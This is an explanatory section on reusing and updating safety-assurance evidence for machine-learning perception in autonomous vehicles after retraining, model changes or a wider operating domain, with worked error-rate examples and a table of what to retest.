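Engineers can't reliably predict how even a small change in the training data will affect a model. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, conclude that retraining may invalidate the safety case and that current practice would require repeating the whole AMLAS process. They want the assurance work to be proportionate to the change.

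One proposal is for developers to first build monitors for assumptions in the safety case that could stop being true. In one example, a classifier is right 87% of the time and meets the relevant object once in ten hours, so it makes an error about every 77 hours. If the vehicle starts meeting the object every hour, the errors come about every 8 hours, although the model is as accurate as before. A monitor that counts detections would prompt a review, and the reviewers might restrict where the vehicle operates instead of retraining the model.

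If the developers do retrain, Picardi and colleagues hope to reuse part of the safety case. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which engineers freeze some of a network's layers and retrain the others. Evidence about the old data and the frozen layers might then remain valid, though they acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for this kind of partial assurance. Checks on the old images and their labels seem much safer to reuse than evidence about the frozen layers. A frozen layer performs the same calculation as before, but the retrained layers may use its results differently, so detection rates measured before retraining do not carry over.

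The safety case template by Salay and colleagues saves more work because its structure depends on the perception task and its test sets don't depend on the model. After retraining, engineers measure the single-frame error rates again and recalculate everything in the safety case that depends on them. This suits a model that changes every few weeks. However, single-frame error rates don't show longer runs of misses, so engineers should check for those as well.

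An update can also introduce new failures even when the average improves. Suppose the old detector missed 100 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 80. The new version may have fixed 50 old misses and introduced 30 others. Those 30 deserve the closest attention, because nobody has tested whether the monitor or the lidar catches them. In the driving experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, new failures of this kind made the car less safe even though its controller had improved.

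*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends keeping a set of regression tests, which check that a new version still handles what earlier versions could, and rerunning them after hardware changes too. It also recommends recording which component versions each check used, so that changing a component marks the checks that depend on it as stale. Assurance cases soon grow large enough to need such a record. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which includes a case study of Wayve's driving system, describes assurance cases with more than 150 parts.

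*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that turn images and instructions into a robot's actions, describes exhaustive regression testing as impractical because the range of possible inputs is so large.

A maturity rating only partly holds after retraining. Version control and code quality may be as good as before, but any level based on test results needs new results.

### Moving into a wider operating domain

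Evidence is easier to reuse in new conditions if engineers keep it separate for each kind of condition. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operating domain into situations. Combining rain or no rain, low or high wind, and day or night gives eight situations. The method estimates how often the component fails in each situation and weights these estimates by how often each situation occurs.

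Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 5% in rain. In a city where 10% of the driving is in rain, it misses 1.4% overall. In a city where 40% is in rain, it misses 2.6%. If the streets are otherwise similar, the manufacturer can calculate the second city's figure by reusing both measured rates and changing only the share of driving in rain, which it could not do from the 1.4% figure alone.

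Snow is different if the detector has never driven in it. Herd and colleagues calculate the uncertainty for a situation as

*u* = *W* / (*n* + *W*),

where *n* is the number of observations and *W* is usually the number of possible outcomes, here two (success or failure). After 998 observations in dry weather, *u* is 0.002. For snow it is 1, however much the detector has driven elsewhere. The method treats observations within a situation as separate trials with roughly the same chance of failure, so consecutive frames of one pedestrian should count only once. Herd and colleagues evaluate one component at a time and leave combinations of components to future work.

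Shahbeigi and colleagues organise requirements in a similar way. They start with one part of the domain, such as sunny weather, then add another, such as rain, and check which requirements still hold. They also record the conditions they judged irrelevant to the model, so a later team can see what to reconsider.

### What to keep and what to retest

How much to retest depends on the change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests targeted regression tests for minor changes, but possibly a new evaluation of the whole system if the machine's body, core behaviour or exposure to hazards changes. The table below assumes only one thing changes at a time.

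| Change | What stays valid | What to retest | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | vehicle hazards and requirements; test sets that the developers did not use for training | detection rates, runs of misses, cases the old version handled, monitor coverage, misses shared with a second channel | the new model can fail in new places even if its average improves |
| Compressed model | requirements, test sets and training-data records | detection results and processing time on the vehicle's own computer | less precise weights can alter detections, and a different speed alters the delay |
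| New planner | the detector's results on recorded images | required detection distance, tolerable runs of misses, closed-loop behaviour | the planner determines how long the car waits and which errors matter |
| New sensor | vehicle hazards and the list of scenarios to test | detection results with the new sensor's data; failures it shares with other sensors | the model learned from the old sensor's data |
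| Wider operating domain | results for the old conditions, if recorded separately | hazards, braking, detection and monitoring in the new conditions; the overall failure rate | new conditions bring new hazards and change how often the old ones occur |
| New monitor | the component's failure rate, if measured without a monitor | coverage, unnecessary interventions, time to react, safety of the fallback | the old monitor's coverage says nothing about which failures the new one stops |
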